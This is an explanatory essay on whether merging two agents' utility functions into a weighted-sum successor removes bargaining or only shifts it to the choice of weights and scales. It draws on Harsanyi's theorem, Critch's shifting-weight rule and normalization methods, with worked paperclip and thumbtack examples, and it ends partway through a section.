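# Whether merging utility functions removes bargaining or only moves it to the choice of weights

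## Merging utility functions and the objection that it only moves the bargaining

Two agents with different goals can fight over resources, trade, divide them and separate, or merge. In a merger, they jointly build a successor, give it everything they own, and design it to maximize a weighted combination of their utility functions. The idea comes mostly from writing about advanced AI systems, which might be able to inspect and rebuild one another in ways that people and states cannot. It raises questions in bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement. The main one is whether a merger removes the bargaining or only moves it to the choice of weights.

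A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. When an agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it ranks actions by expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. An outcome with utility 0.5 is therefore as good for that agent as a coin toss between an outcome with utility 1 and one with utility 0.

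The zero and unit of an agent's utilities are arbitrary. An agent that adds 10 to all its utilities, or doubles them, still makes the same choices, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how warm it is. This arbitrariness is harmless for a single agent, but it matters a good deal once someone proposes to add one agent's utilities to another's.

The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes at which no party can gain unless another loses. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example in which Alice has ten units of a resource and Bob has five. Alice's utility is the total number of units the two spend on her goal. Bob's goal has diminishing returns on each person's spending, so y units from one person give him √(2y), and the two contributions are added. If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about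 3.16. If Alice instead puts one of her units into Bob's goal and Bob puts two of his into hers, Alice gets 11 and Bob about 3.86, so the selfish outcome was not on the frontier. Both want to reach the frontier, but they rank the points on it in opposite orders.

### Where the proposal comes from

The standard starting point is Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a short message to SL4, an early mailing list about superintelligent AI. Dai began with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts, and missing opportunities because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on more agency costs, the expense of getting managers and employees to serve the owners' interests.

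Two AIs face the same choice, and Dai thought merging might suit them much better than it suits companies. They can build a third AI that tries to optimize a weighted average of their two utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. This successor has no interests of its own to keep in check, so the agency costs do not continue indefinitely. The original AIs only have to verify, while building it, that it will optimize the agreed function, and Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. If this analysis is right, any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a single agent.

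Dai lists bargaining first among the costs of trade and writes that merging "avoids some of these", without specifying which. Checking the successor at construction replaces contract enforcement, and pooling all information addresses the missed opportunities. Dai says nothing more about bargaining. The AIs have already agreed on a function and its weights by the time they start building, but Dai does not explain how they reached that agreement.

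Dai ran into the problem of terms within two months, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). In Dai's example, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its favorite item, and 0 otherwise. A successor that maximizes the sum of the two functions will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with the worse chance can predict this, so it refuses to merge. Dai estimated that it should hold out for a nearly even chance of getting its way. Dai was mainly interested in the implications for theories of rationality, but the example also shows that an agent can want a merger in general and still reject the terms it is offered.

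Dai kept the general idea despite the difficulty. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AIs able to merge in this way would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that an AI whose design prevented merging would be at a competitive disadvantage.

The best-known form of the proposal is the writer Scott Alexander's "values handshake". In his example, humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet. A war would waste resources on weapons. The loser might be wiped out or might destroy everything as it lost, and even the winner could end up too weak to face a third party. Both AIs can also predict the odds of winning in advance, so they would gain little by fighting. If the paperclip AI would win with probability 60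 percent, the two rewrite themselves as one successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix.

Dai does not say where the terms come from, but Alexander says they come from military strength. With the handshake, the parties avoid the war and get a version of its expected result.

### Bargaining and enforcement

Any conflict of this kind contains two problems. The bargaining problem is how the parties choose which efficient outcome to aim for, and the enforcement problem is how they reach the chosen outcome without anybody cheating.

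The political scientist James Fearon made the same division for relations between states. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) argues that almost every real negotiation involves a coordination problem followed by a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side is better off cheating whatever the other does, though both suffer if both cheat. Governments first have to bargain, because there are always many ways to write an arms or trade treaty and they disagree about which is best. Then they have to stop each other from reneging. Fearon was arguing against colleagues who classed international problems as one type or the other, with agreeing on air traffic rules, for example, classed as coordination.

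A merger mainly addresses the enforcement problem. The two AIs could agree on a design, build the successor at a site both can watch, transfer their resources gradually, and shut themselves down. Nobody would be left who could break the deal. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* lists the reasons rational agents might still end up in a conflict that leaves all of them worse off: they may have private information about their strength or resolve, they may be unable to commit credibly to a peaceful settlement, or they may fail to coordinate on one. In Clifton's account, building a successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty solves the commitment problem.

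Merging utility functions does not solve the problem of coordination. Two agents may each have committed in advance to accept only certain settlements, and there may be none that both would accept. Clifton argues that credible commitments and transparent agents do not solve this problem, because each agent sometimes has to choose its demands without knowing what the other will demand. Better means of commitment could raise the risk of incompatible demands, but they could also reduce the harm, since the agents could commit beforehand to bargain again if their first demands are incompatible.

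The objection to mergers that matters here is that the two agents still have to decide what to write in their successor's code, even if each can check every line of it. Enforcement is also a hard problem, and many people doubt that one AI could ever be sure what another had built, but the objection does not depend on those doubts.

### What the objection claims

The strongest form of the objection is that an instruction to maximize a weighted sum of two utility functions settles almost nothing until someone chooses the weights. With heavy weight on paperclips, the successor is effectively a paperclip maximizer, and with heavy weight on thumbtacks, it is effectively a thumbtack maximizer. Maximizing the sum excludes wasteful outcomes, which neither party wanted anyway, but leaves open the whole Pareto frontier, where the two disagree. Treutlein observes that a weighted sum picks out a point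 (or a flat stretch) of the frontier, and that for any point on the frontier one can find weights that select it. On this view, bargaining over weights is equivalent to bargaining over outcomes.

Supporters of merging have acknowledged that it still leaves the parties with something to bargain over. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two players, perhaps companies or states, thinking about building a machine to act for both of them. Critch expects them to bargain over how far the machine will favor each side. If it maximizes a weighted sum, "the bargaining process could focus on choosing the values of the weights". Critch goes on to reject fixed weights for players with different beliefs about the world, but these players still have to negotiate, although over different terms.

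People who raise the objection may be making any of at least three claims, which need different evidence.

The most modest version of the objection is that something is still undecided after the parties agree to merge. This is close to a mathematical fact. It is false only if some neutral consideration, such as rationality itself, fixes the weights for everyone.

A stronger claim is that power decides what remains open. This is true of the values handshake, where the successor's goals are weighted by each side's odds of victory. Suppose the paperclip AI could not win a war but has a button that would destroy half of everything the other side values. By the same logic, the successor should care more about paperclips because of the button, even though nobody ever presses it. This raises the worry that a merger rewards whoever is best at making threats. Still, the claim about power does not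 follow from the modest one. Two agents could settle an open question by tossing a coin or adopting a rule that ignores strength, though it is hard to explain why the stronger agent would agree to that.

The most damaging claim is that settling the terms can be as wasteful as the conflict that the merger was supposed to prevent. Fearon supplies the best argument for it. Theorists had generally held that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because the prospect of future retaliation deters cheating. In Fearon's model, this expectation does make agreements easier to enforce, but it also gives states a reason to bargain harder and delay, because better terms are worth more the longer a deal will last. Fearon thought this might explain the early Cold War arms competition better than the standard theory did. A merger is about as durable as an agreement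 can be, because no one will be around later to renegotiate it, and it covers everything the parties own. Critch raises a related concern that players who find the bargaining too difficult or complicated will give up and build separate, competing machines.

That is a good reason to take the claim about losses from bargaining seriously, though it falls well short of proof. Fearon shows that the parties have an incentive to hold out, but not that holding out must use up the whole gain from agreement. Real negotiations also drag on in large part because each side is uncertain about the other's bottom line, and AIs that could open themselves to inspection might have much less of this uncertainty. The claim about losses is also in some tension with the claim about power. If relative strength fixed the weights mechanically, and both sides could see how strong each was, they would have little left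 to argue about and would settle quickly, though the result might be ugly.

### Paperclips and thumbtacks

In a simple example, agent A wants paperclips and agent B wants thumbtacks. Together they control a fixed stock of resources, of which a share x goes to paperclips and the rest, 1−x, to thumbtacks. A's utility is √x and B's is √(1−x). The square roots mean diminishing returns, so the first quarter of the resources gives an agent half the utility it would get from the whole.

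| Share spent on paperclips (x) | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The squares of the two utilities always add up to 1, so on a graph with A's utility on one axis and B's on the other, the possible outcomes form a quarter circle. The whole curve is the Pareto frontier, because any change in x that helps one agent hurts the other.

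In the values handshake, suppose both agents know that A would win a war with probability 0.6. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the winner takes everything and the fighting destroys nothing. War then has an expected utility of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A prefers any merger with x above 0.36 to war, and B prefers any merger with x below 0.84. So even though they agree completely about the odds, they could still settle on anything between 36% and 84% of the universe in paperclips. If war is destructive, the range is wider.

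An agreement on "a 60-40 mix" is incomplete because the phrase has more than one meaning. It could mean that 60 percent of the resources go to paperclips, or that the successor maximizes 0.6√x + 0.4√(1−x). In the second case, the best ratio of paperclip resources to thumbtack resources is the square of the ratio of the weights, or 2.25 to 1, so the successor spends about 69 percent on paperclips. B therefore has good reason to care which meaning the agents intended.

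Before they can build a successor by way of weights, A and B have several things to agree on:

1. The scales. If B writes down its utility as 2√(1−x), its preferences are exactly what they were, but a successor that gives equal weight to both functions now spends 20 percent on paperclips where it would have spent 50. A weight means nothing until there is a normalization, a rule that fixes the units.
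2. The disagreement point, which is what each of them gets if there is no merger. It might be war, or an uneasy peace in which each keeps what it holds. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a paper that translates game theory into the terms of machine learning, describes this fallback as something a designer must specify and usually leaves implicit.
3. The rule that turns the scales and the fallback into an outcome, called a bargaining solution. Established rules disagree. The same paper has two agents divide a pie, one of whom values it in simple proportion to the size of the slice while the other has diminishing returns. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two gains, gives the first agent two thirds of the pie. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives both the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for, gives that agent about 62 percent.
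4. The facts that go into all this, above all what each agent really wants and how strong it really is. Each would gain by having the other believe something convenient.

With only one number at stake, A and B could agree directly on x, say one half, and work out afterwards which weights produce it, without discussing scales. But a successor that runs for a very long time will face choices its makers did not foresee, and for those it needs the weights, not just a figure for today's resources. This approach also gives A no reason to accept one half. An agent that expects to win a war six times out of ten will probably ask for more, and B, which prefers any x below 0.84 to fighting, has to decide how much to concede.

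## Why a merged agent needs weights and why rationality does not supply them

There are good mathematical reasons to build the successor around a weighted sum of the two utility functions, but they don't fix the weights. If they did, A and B would have nothing left to argue about once both had agreed to be rational, and the objection to merging would fail. It is fairly easy to see where the proofs leave the weights open.

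### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the main result in 1955. Harsanyi was writing about ethics, and wanted to know how an impartial observer should rank outcomes for a whole society. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. Every individual ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility.
2. So does the observer.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everybody, the observer ranks it at least as high, and if it is also better for somebody, the observer ranks it higher. The name for this condition is ex-ante Pareto, "ex ante" because people judge the prospects before they know how things will turn out.

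It follows that the observer's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, with a positive weight for each of them.

In a merger, the successor takes the observer's place, and the assumptions suit it quite well, since A and B would be unlikely to build a successor that turned down a plan they both preferred. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that an AI that serves many people may make a choice that is bad for every one of them if it maximizes anything other than a weighted sum of their utilities. (CEV is a proposal to give an AI the goals that humanity would have on reflection.)

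Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025) gives a proof that needs very little mathematics. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each of their scales can run from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. The observer's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. Ann values an apple at a, and Bob values a strawberry at s. How good is it, on the observer's scale, if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry?

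Suppose Ann and Bob face one of two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both gambles, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Neither cares which gamble they face, so by ex-ante Pareto the observer can't care either. Since the observer also ranks gambles by expected utility, the value of the apple and the strawberry together must equal the value of Ann's apple alone plus the value of Bob's strawberry alone.

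When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the observer has to follow Ann's ranking. Ann's apple alone is therefore worth aw, where w is the value the observer puts on Ann getting a banana and Bob a coconut. In the same way, Bob's strawberry alone is worth sv, where v is the value the observer puts on Bob getting a banana and Ann a coconut. The total is the weighted sum aw + sv.

So Ann's weight is the value the observer assigns to an outcome in which Ann gets the best fruit and Bob gets the worst. The three assumptions don't determine this value, because any positive w and v that add up to 1 satisfy them. A successor that counts Ann 99 times as heavily as Bob is as rational as one that counts them equally.

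An impartial observer may well have a considered view of such cases, but A and B share no such view, because they disagree about how good it would be for paperclips to get everything and thumbtacks nothing. In the comments under the LessWrong post, Dai made a similar distinction between altruism and bargaining. Someone who designs an AI purely out of concern for others can choose the weights by conscience, but if some of those people can shut the project down, the designer has to offer them terms they will accept.

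Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that one can remove the weights from the formula by building them into the units of the individual utilities. The choice of units then determines whatever the choice of weights determined before.

Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about how strongly the theorem supports utilitarianism. Amartya Sen thought that Harsanyi had proved "representation theorems" with little ethical import. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen by assuming a utilitarian ranking that orders riskless outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. They prove that any observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then evaluate social states by a weighted variant of that sum. This is a serious defence of the theorem's relevance to ethics, but it does not determine which weights A and B should use.

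Relaxing the assumption that the parties know exactly what they want doesn't help either. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study agents who each have a set of utility functions and withhold judgment when the functions in the set conflict. Their condition is that if no individual thinks one prospect is at least as good as another, the group doesn't think so either. This holds exactly when, for every way of picking one utility function per person, the group's set contains a weighted sum of the functions picked, with weights that are nonnegative and not all zero. The weights can differ from one combination to the next, so two AIs that were unsure of their own goals might have many weights to bargain over instead of one.

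### Reading the weights off an outcome

Harsanyi's theorem starts from a rational successor. A companion result starts from an outcome that the parties have already chosen.

The pairs of expected utilities that A and B could reach together form a region on a graph with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. If lotteries are available, the region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A coin toss between two outcomes, for example, gives the pair of expected utilities halfway between theirs. Because the region is convex, every point on the Pareto frontier maximizes some weighted sum of the two utilities.

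The proof needs one line on the graph. Pick a point P on the frontier. No point of the region lies both above P and to its right, because such a point would be better for both parties. The region and the set of points that are better for both are therefore two convex sets that don't overlap, and it is always possible to draw a straight line between two such sets. Here the line passes through P. It can't slope upwards, because some of the points that are better for both would then fall on the wrong side. A line that slopes downwards, or is level or vertical, has an equation of the form

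w × (A's utility) + v × (B's utility) = constant

in which neither w nor v is negative. P is on the line and no point of the region is beyond it, so P maximizes the weighted sum.

The slope gives the weights. If, near P, each small gain in A's utility lowers B's by twice as much, then A's weight is twice B's. In the paperclip and thumbtack example, the frontier is a quarter circle. A tangent to a circle is perpendicular to the radius, so the weights are in the same ratio as the utilities. If A and B have agreed to spend 64 percent on paperclips, A's utility is 0.8 and B's is 0.6, so the weights are 4 to 3, or about 0.57 and 0.43.

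Weights can be read equally well off outcomes that nobody would defend. Suppose A bullies B into accepting 4 percent of the resources. Their utilities are about 0.98 and 0.20, so the successor counts A's utility almost five times as heavily as B's. These weights accurately describe the surrender, but they give B no reason to surrender. Weights read off the result of a negotiation, a coin toss or a robbery likewise only describe what happened.

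Economists often interpret the weights as bargaining power for this reason. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) treats a group as coordinated if its consumption maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and describes the weights as each individual's bargaining power or relative importance. This interpretation is reasonable, but it would be circular to explain the weights this way, because without a theory of how the parties bargain, nobody can measure bargaining power independently and derive the weights from it.

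*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) works out how weights of zero affect the exact statement of the companion result. If both weights are positive, any outcome that maximizes the weighted sum is on the frontier, but positive weights can't reach every point on the frontier. In the running example, a successor that puts any positive weight on thumbtacks makes at least a few, so an outcome with only paperclips requires a weight of exactly zero for B.

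Zero weights cause a different problem, because they can allow waste. If A's utility stopped rising at 80 percent of the resources, a successor that ignored B would be indifferent between giving B the remaining fifth and destroying it. Che and colleagues fix this by maximizing in rounds. The planner first maximizes one weighted sum, then uses a new set of weights to choose among the outcomes that tie, and so on, with positive weights for everybody in the last round. They prove that an outcome is Pareto optimal if and only if it remains after some such sequence of rounds. A party that is about to lose everything in a merger should therefore at least ask for its utility to be used to break ties, since this would not lower the winner's utility.

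They also show that the successive weights correspond to relative bargaining power in a many-round version of Nash's bargaining model. Even in that model, A's weight differs from A's bargaining power. If both fallbacks are zero, a bargaining power of 0.6 gives A 60 percent of the resources, but the weight that produces this split is 0.55.

Rationality and efficiency together reduce the dispute between A and B to the choice of one number, A's weight w, with B's weight being 1−w, but they allow any value of w. Critch acknowledges that a machine that maximizes the first player's utility "without regard for player 2" is Pareto optimal, though two nations would be unlikely to agree to build it.

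### What a 60-40 weighting does

Even after A and B settle on a number, they may be surprised by what it gets them. A successor with weight w on paperclips chooses the share x that maximizes w√x + (1−w)√(1−x). At the best x, moving a little more of the resources to paperclips adds exactly as much to A's term as it takes from B's, which gives

√x / √(1−x) = w / (1−w)

and, after squaring and rearranging,

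x = w² / (w² + (1−w)²)

| Weight on A | Share spent on paperclips | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 36% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.55 | 60% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 0.60 | 69% | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 94% | 0.97 | 0.24 |

This is why 60-40 weights give A 69 percent of the universe. B would lose about 9 percent of the universe by mistaking those weights for a 60-40 split. A 60-40 split needs weights of about 0.55 and 0.45.

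The gap between weights and shares depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each agent's utility were the logarithm of its share, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would produce exactly a 60-40 split. If utility were the share raised to the power 0.9, which is nearly linear, the same weights would give A about 98 percent. So weights that seem to favor A only mildly may give it nearly everything, and the parties can't tell whether they do until they have looked at the shapes of both utility functions.

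Rationality doesn't determine the weights in the values handshake either. Both agents prefer a merger to war if it puts 36 to 84 percent of the resources into paperclips, which corresponds to a w between about 0.43 and 0.70. Equal weights and 60-40 weights are both in this range, and a successor with either would be perfectly rational.

### Flat frontiers

In the limiting case, where returns don't diminish at all, A's utility is x, the share of resources spent on paperclips, and B's is 1−x, so the frontier is a straight line. With equal weights, the weighted sum is 0.5 for every split, and the successor has no reason to choose one over another. With a weight of 0.51 on A, it spends everything on paperclips. No choice of weights makes an even split the only optimum.

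A and B can still get an even split, but they have to agree on something besides the weights. They could write a tie-break into the successor, such as "when indifferent, divide equally". This is fragile because exact ties are rare. If paperclips turn out to be one percent cheaper to make than thumbtacks, the successor is no longer indifferent and makes only paperclips.

The two AIs in Dai's example of paperclips and staples are worse off, because each needs at least 60 percent of the universe and an even split satisfies neither. Suppose the paperclip project would succeed with probability 0.99 and the staple project with probability 0.98. With equal weights, the merged successor chooses paperclips, and with a little more weight on staples, it chooses staples. If the weights on paperclips and staples are exactly 98 to 99, it is indifferent between paperclips, staples and a coin toss. The AIs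 want the coin toss, because it gives the paperclip AI a 49.5 percent chance of success and the staple AI a 49 percent chance. But Dai pointed out that an agent that maximizes expected utility can never value a lottery above its best possible outcome, because the lottery's value is an average of the outcomes' values. Dai concluded that two rational AIs may be willing to merge only into an irrational one.

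The obvious way out is to toss the coin first and then build a pure paperclip maximizer or a pure staple maximizer, depending on the result. In the comments under the LessWrong post, Dai accepted that this technically works but found it unsatisfying, because the two AIs have to find the right lottery on their own and the successor doesn't embody their joint preferences. Dai summarized the problem by saying that this kind of rationality doesn't seem to be "closed under bargaining".

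The coin doesn't get rid of the bargaining, because somebody has to set the odds. Dai's version in the comments raises the threshold to 90 percent of the universe and gives each AI a 30 percent chance of winning a war. Any coin that gives each AI more than a 30 percent chance of winning is then better than war for both, so they have to bargain over the probability instead of a weight.

As another repair, Critch suggests adjusting the two utility functions slightly so that the frontier curves and weights can again pick out a specific point. Suppose A and B each subtract one hundredth of the square of their share from their utility. Equal weights now produce an even split, but the successor goes from spending almost nothing on paperclips to spending almost everything as A's weight moves from 0.495 to 0.505. Because the full range of outcomes falls within one percent of the range of weights,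 a small error in either utility function would determine the outcome.

Frontiers can also have corners, where the opposite happens and a range of weights selects the same outcome. Suppose half of the resources are twice as good for paperclips as for thumbtacks, the other half are twice as good for thumbtacks, and returns don't diminish. Using each half for what it does best gives each agent two thirds of the most it could get. Every weight between one third and two thirds selects this arrangement, so A and B can't change the outcome by bargaining over the weight within that range. Bargaining over weights is equivalent to bargaining over outcomes only where the frontier curves smoothly.

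### When the parties disagree about the facts

All of this assumes that A and B have the same beliefs about what will happen. Dai's second example in 2008 drops that assumption. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and can try combinations the next day for $1 each. Each AI values the contents at 3 units of utility and the best other use of $1 at 2 units. Each is 90 percent sure that its guess at the combination is right, but their guesses differ because they started from different prior beliefs.

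If the AIs stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units. If they merge into an agent that averages their beliefs, that agent gives each guess a probability of 0.45. Each guess is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units, less than the 2 units needed to try it, so the merged agent tries neither. Each AI foresees this and refuses to merge.

The cautious successor has a point. Two different combinations can't both be right, so they can't each have a 0.9 chance of being right. If only the AI that opens the safe gets the contents, the two attempts together cost 4 units and can win at most 3. But each AI thinks the other is mistaken, and neither will give up what it sees as a good bet to save the other from a bad one.

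Critch found that for a successor to be efficient in both parties' judgment, it must assess A's utility with A's beliefs and B's utility with B's beliefs. It must also update the weights as it makes observations, multiplying each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to those observations.

The reason is a matter of collecting terms. Before the successor starts, A's expected utility from a plan is a sum over everything the successor might observe. Each term is the probability that A gives to an observation times the utility that A then expects from the successor's response. B's expected utility has the same structure with B's numbers. Multiply A's sum by w and B's by 1−w, add them, and put together the two terms for a given observation o:

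w × P_A(o) × E_A(o) + (1−w) × P_B(o) × E_B(o)

P_A(o) is the probability A gave to the observation, and E_A(o) is A's expected utility from the response to it. The successor's response to one observation does not affect the terms for the others, so the best plan maximizes this expression separately for each o. After seeing o, the successor therefore acts as if A's weight were w × P_A(o) and B's were (1−w) × P_B(o). The same reasoning applies at the next observation.

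Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and the successor observes something to which A had given probability 0.9 and B had given 0.3. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, which become 0.75 and 0.25 when rescaled to add up to 1. In the running example, these new weights raise the share spent on paperclips from 50 percent to 90 percent. If the successor had instead observed the opposite, to which A had given 0.1 and B had given 0.7, the new weights would have been 0.125 and 0.875, and the share spent on paperclips would have fallen to 2 percent.

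Both agents prefer this arrangement to a fixed even split. By its own beliefs, A expects a utility of about 0.87 and B expects about 0.79, whereas the even split gives each 0.71.

Critch and Russell (2017) prove the same theorem in *Servant of Many Masters* and illustrate it with a cake. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the color. Each gets 20 units of utility from half the cake and 30 from all of it. If a robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the color, each expects 27 units, compared with 20 from an equal division. No robot with fixed weights can match this. Such a robot always gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below one third, always gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds, and cuts the cake in half for any weight in between. When the principals share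 the same beliefs, they assign the same probability to every observation, so the weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum as a special case.

The rule also works for the safe. If each guess, and the dollar spent on it, matters only to the AI that made the guess, the successor compares 2.7 with 2 for each AI and tries both combinations.

Critch shows that such a successor behaves exactly like an ordinary expected-utility maximizer with one peculiar belief. It believes that a biased coin flip decided at the outset whether it lives in the world A describes, where A's goal is the right one, or the world B describes, where B's is. The initial weights are its prior probabilities for the two worlds, and the weights shift through ordinary Bayesian updating. The design works even if nobody thinks this belief is true.

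Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) developed the idea for a machine learning audience in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. They implemented a simple agent of this kind and examined its behavior in a simple environment.

### Whether shifting weights end the bargaining

The shifting rule removes one kind of later bargaining. When news favors A's view of the world, A and B don't need to renegotiate their shares, because the rule already determines how the shares change. Critch and Russell caution that when the contract is between people, the parties must remain willing to honor it after its implicit bets have been settled and one party has lost. This is less of a problem for a full merger than for most contracts, because the loser no longer exists as a separate agent that could walk away.

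The opening weights, however, become stakes in a bet on whose predictions are better, and the results can outweigh the initial split. Suppose B bargains hard and starts with 0.99 of the weight. Five observations in a row that A had thought three times as likely as B had would raise A's weight from 0.01 to 0.71.

Economists knew of a similar effect in markets. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied which consumers still have anything to consume in the long run when their beliefs differ. They found that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, this depends entirely on the consumers' beliefs and how heavily they discount the future. QuantEcon's lecture on their work, *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, traces the result to the same ratio of probabilities that changes the weights in Critch's rule. The market result suggests that in a long-lived successor,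 a party's negotiated weight may matter much less than whether the party was right about the world, provided the weight isn't zero. The negotiated weight would matter most for the successor's early decisions, before much evidence is in.

It is also doubtful whether A and B should want the bet. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* argues that a change everybody welcomes is less compelling when they welcome it because their beliefs differ. A trade between someone who prefers apples and someone who prefers bananas leaves both with more of what they like, but when two people trade because they disagree about the odds, at least one of them is wrong.

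Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) propose a test for such cases. An allocation fails if it is inefficient under every belief that lies between the parties' own. The bet between A and B fails this test. If the true probability of the observation is 0.6, halfway between A's 0.9 and B's 0.3, the shifting weights give A an expected utility of about 0.63 and B about 0.59. A fixed share of 53 percent for paperclips would give them about 0.73 and 0.69. For any other probability between theirs, a different fixed share would also leave both better off than the bet. Because returns diminish, a share that swings between 90 percent and 2 percent gives both less expected utility than a suitable fixed share, and the bet looks attractive to them only because their beliefs conflict.

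A and B have to accept the successor's design beforehand, when each still thinks its own beliefs are the accurate ones, so both prefer a successor that bets on their disagreement to one that ignores it. A benevolent designer could reasonably have the successor use its own probabilities instead, on the grounds that it will forecast better than either A or B. The LessWrong post takes roughly this view of an AI that serves humanity.

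How much of this applies to advanced AIs depends on why they disagree. Critch assumes that the parties already know each other's beliefs and have chosen not to change their own. If Alice knows that Bob has seen things she hasn't, she should want to learn from him first, and might give up some of her weight in exchange for the information. Dai's original merger pools everything the two AIs know. If they disagreed only because they had seen different evidence, pooling it would end the disagreement and the weights would stay fixed, but the AIs would also have to negotiate what each gets for its information. If the disagreement comes from different priors, as it does with the safe, pooling won't remove it.

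Disagreement about the facts can enlarge what the parties have to bargain over. When A and B share the same beliefs, both prefer a merger to war only if A's weight is between about 0.43 and 0.70. Adding the bet with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, while keeping the odds of war the same, widens the range for A's opening weight to between about 0.23 and 0.91. Each expects to win the bet, so each would accept a worse opening weight than before if it had to. This makes a merger more likely, as Critch hoped, but it also gives both of them more to gain by holding out for a better weight.

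## Putting the two utility functions on a common scale

Equal weights split the resources evenly between paperclips and thumbtacks only while A and B keep their original units. A can raise its share from 50 to 80 percent by doubling its utility numbers before signing. Multiplying them by 3 raises its share to 90 percent, and multiplying them by 10 raises it to 99 percent. B could gain in the same way.

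B can undo the doubling by insisting on half as much weight for A. The successor's choices depend only on each party's weight multiplied by its unit, so two AIs that have agreed on "equal weights" and nothing else still have the whole division to bargain over. (The zero doesn't matter here. Adding 10 to A's utility raises the sum by 10 whatever the successor does.)

A normalization takes the units from the utility functions themselves, and sometimes from the parties' situation too, so that neither party can simply pick its own. Most of the proposed rules agree about the original example, because A's and B's functions are mirror images and a rule that treats them alike gives each party half. To see where the rules differ, suppose that B's returns no longer diminish. A's utility is still √x, but B's is now 1−x. If the successor multiplies A's utility by a and B's by b, it maximizes a√x + b(1−x),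 and the best share for paperclips is

x = (a / 2b)²

or everything, if the formula gives more than 1.

### Equal range

The simplest rule gives each party's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best outcome a utility of 1:

normalized utility = (utility − worst) / (best − worst)

Both functions already run from 0 to 1, so the weights a and b are equal, and the successor spends 25 percent of the resources on paperclips. A gets half of its maximum utility and B gets three quarters. The first quarter of the resources is very valuable to A, but beyond that point the successor adds more to the sum by making thumbtacks.

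In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong compared five normalizations and called this one the dumbest, but found that it had the best formal properties. It treats a utility function and its exact opposite alike, and it is the only one of the five that gives the same result if somebody lists an option twice.

The weakness of scaling by range is that it depends entirely on the best and worst available outcomes. Suppose the resources could also go into a solvent that destroys every existing paperclip, which A rates at −1 and B at 0. Neither wants the solvent, but making it available doubles A's range. This halves the weight of each unit of A's original utility, and A's share falls from 25 percent to about 6.

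Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a similar case of a grant-maker torn between a theory that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. With their numbers and equal confidence in the two theories, range normalization favors a project to eradicate a disease. If somebody also applies for money to inject rats with random chemicals, which both theories rank last or tied for last, range normalization favors cash transfers instead. They point out that measuring the spread only over options on the Pareto frontier avoids this. Doing so would also remove the solvent's effect, but A and B would have to agree to it, and B does better if they don't.

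### Equal variance

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for a different rule. They write mainly about a person unsure which moral theory is right, but they think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people. Their standard is the principle of equal say, which holds that theories the person is equally confident in should have equal influence on what the person does.

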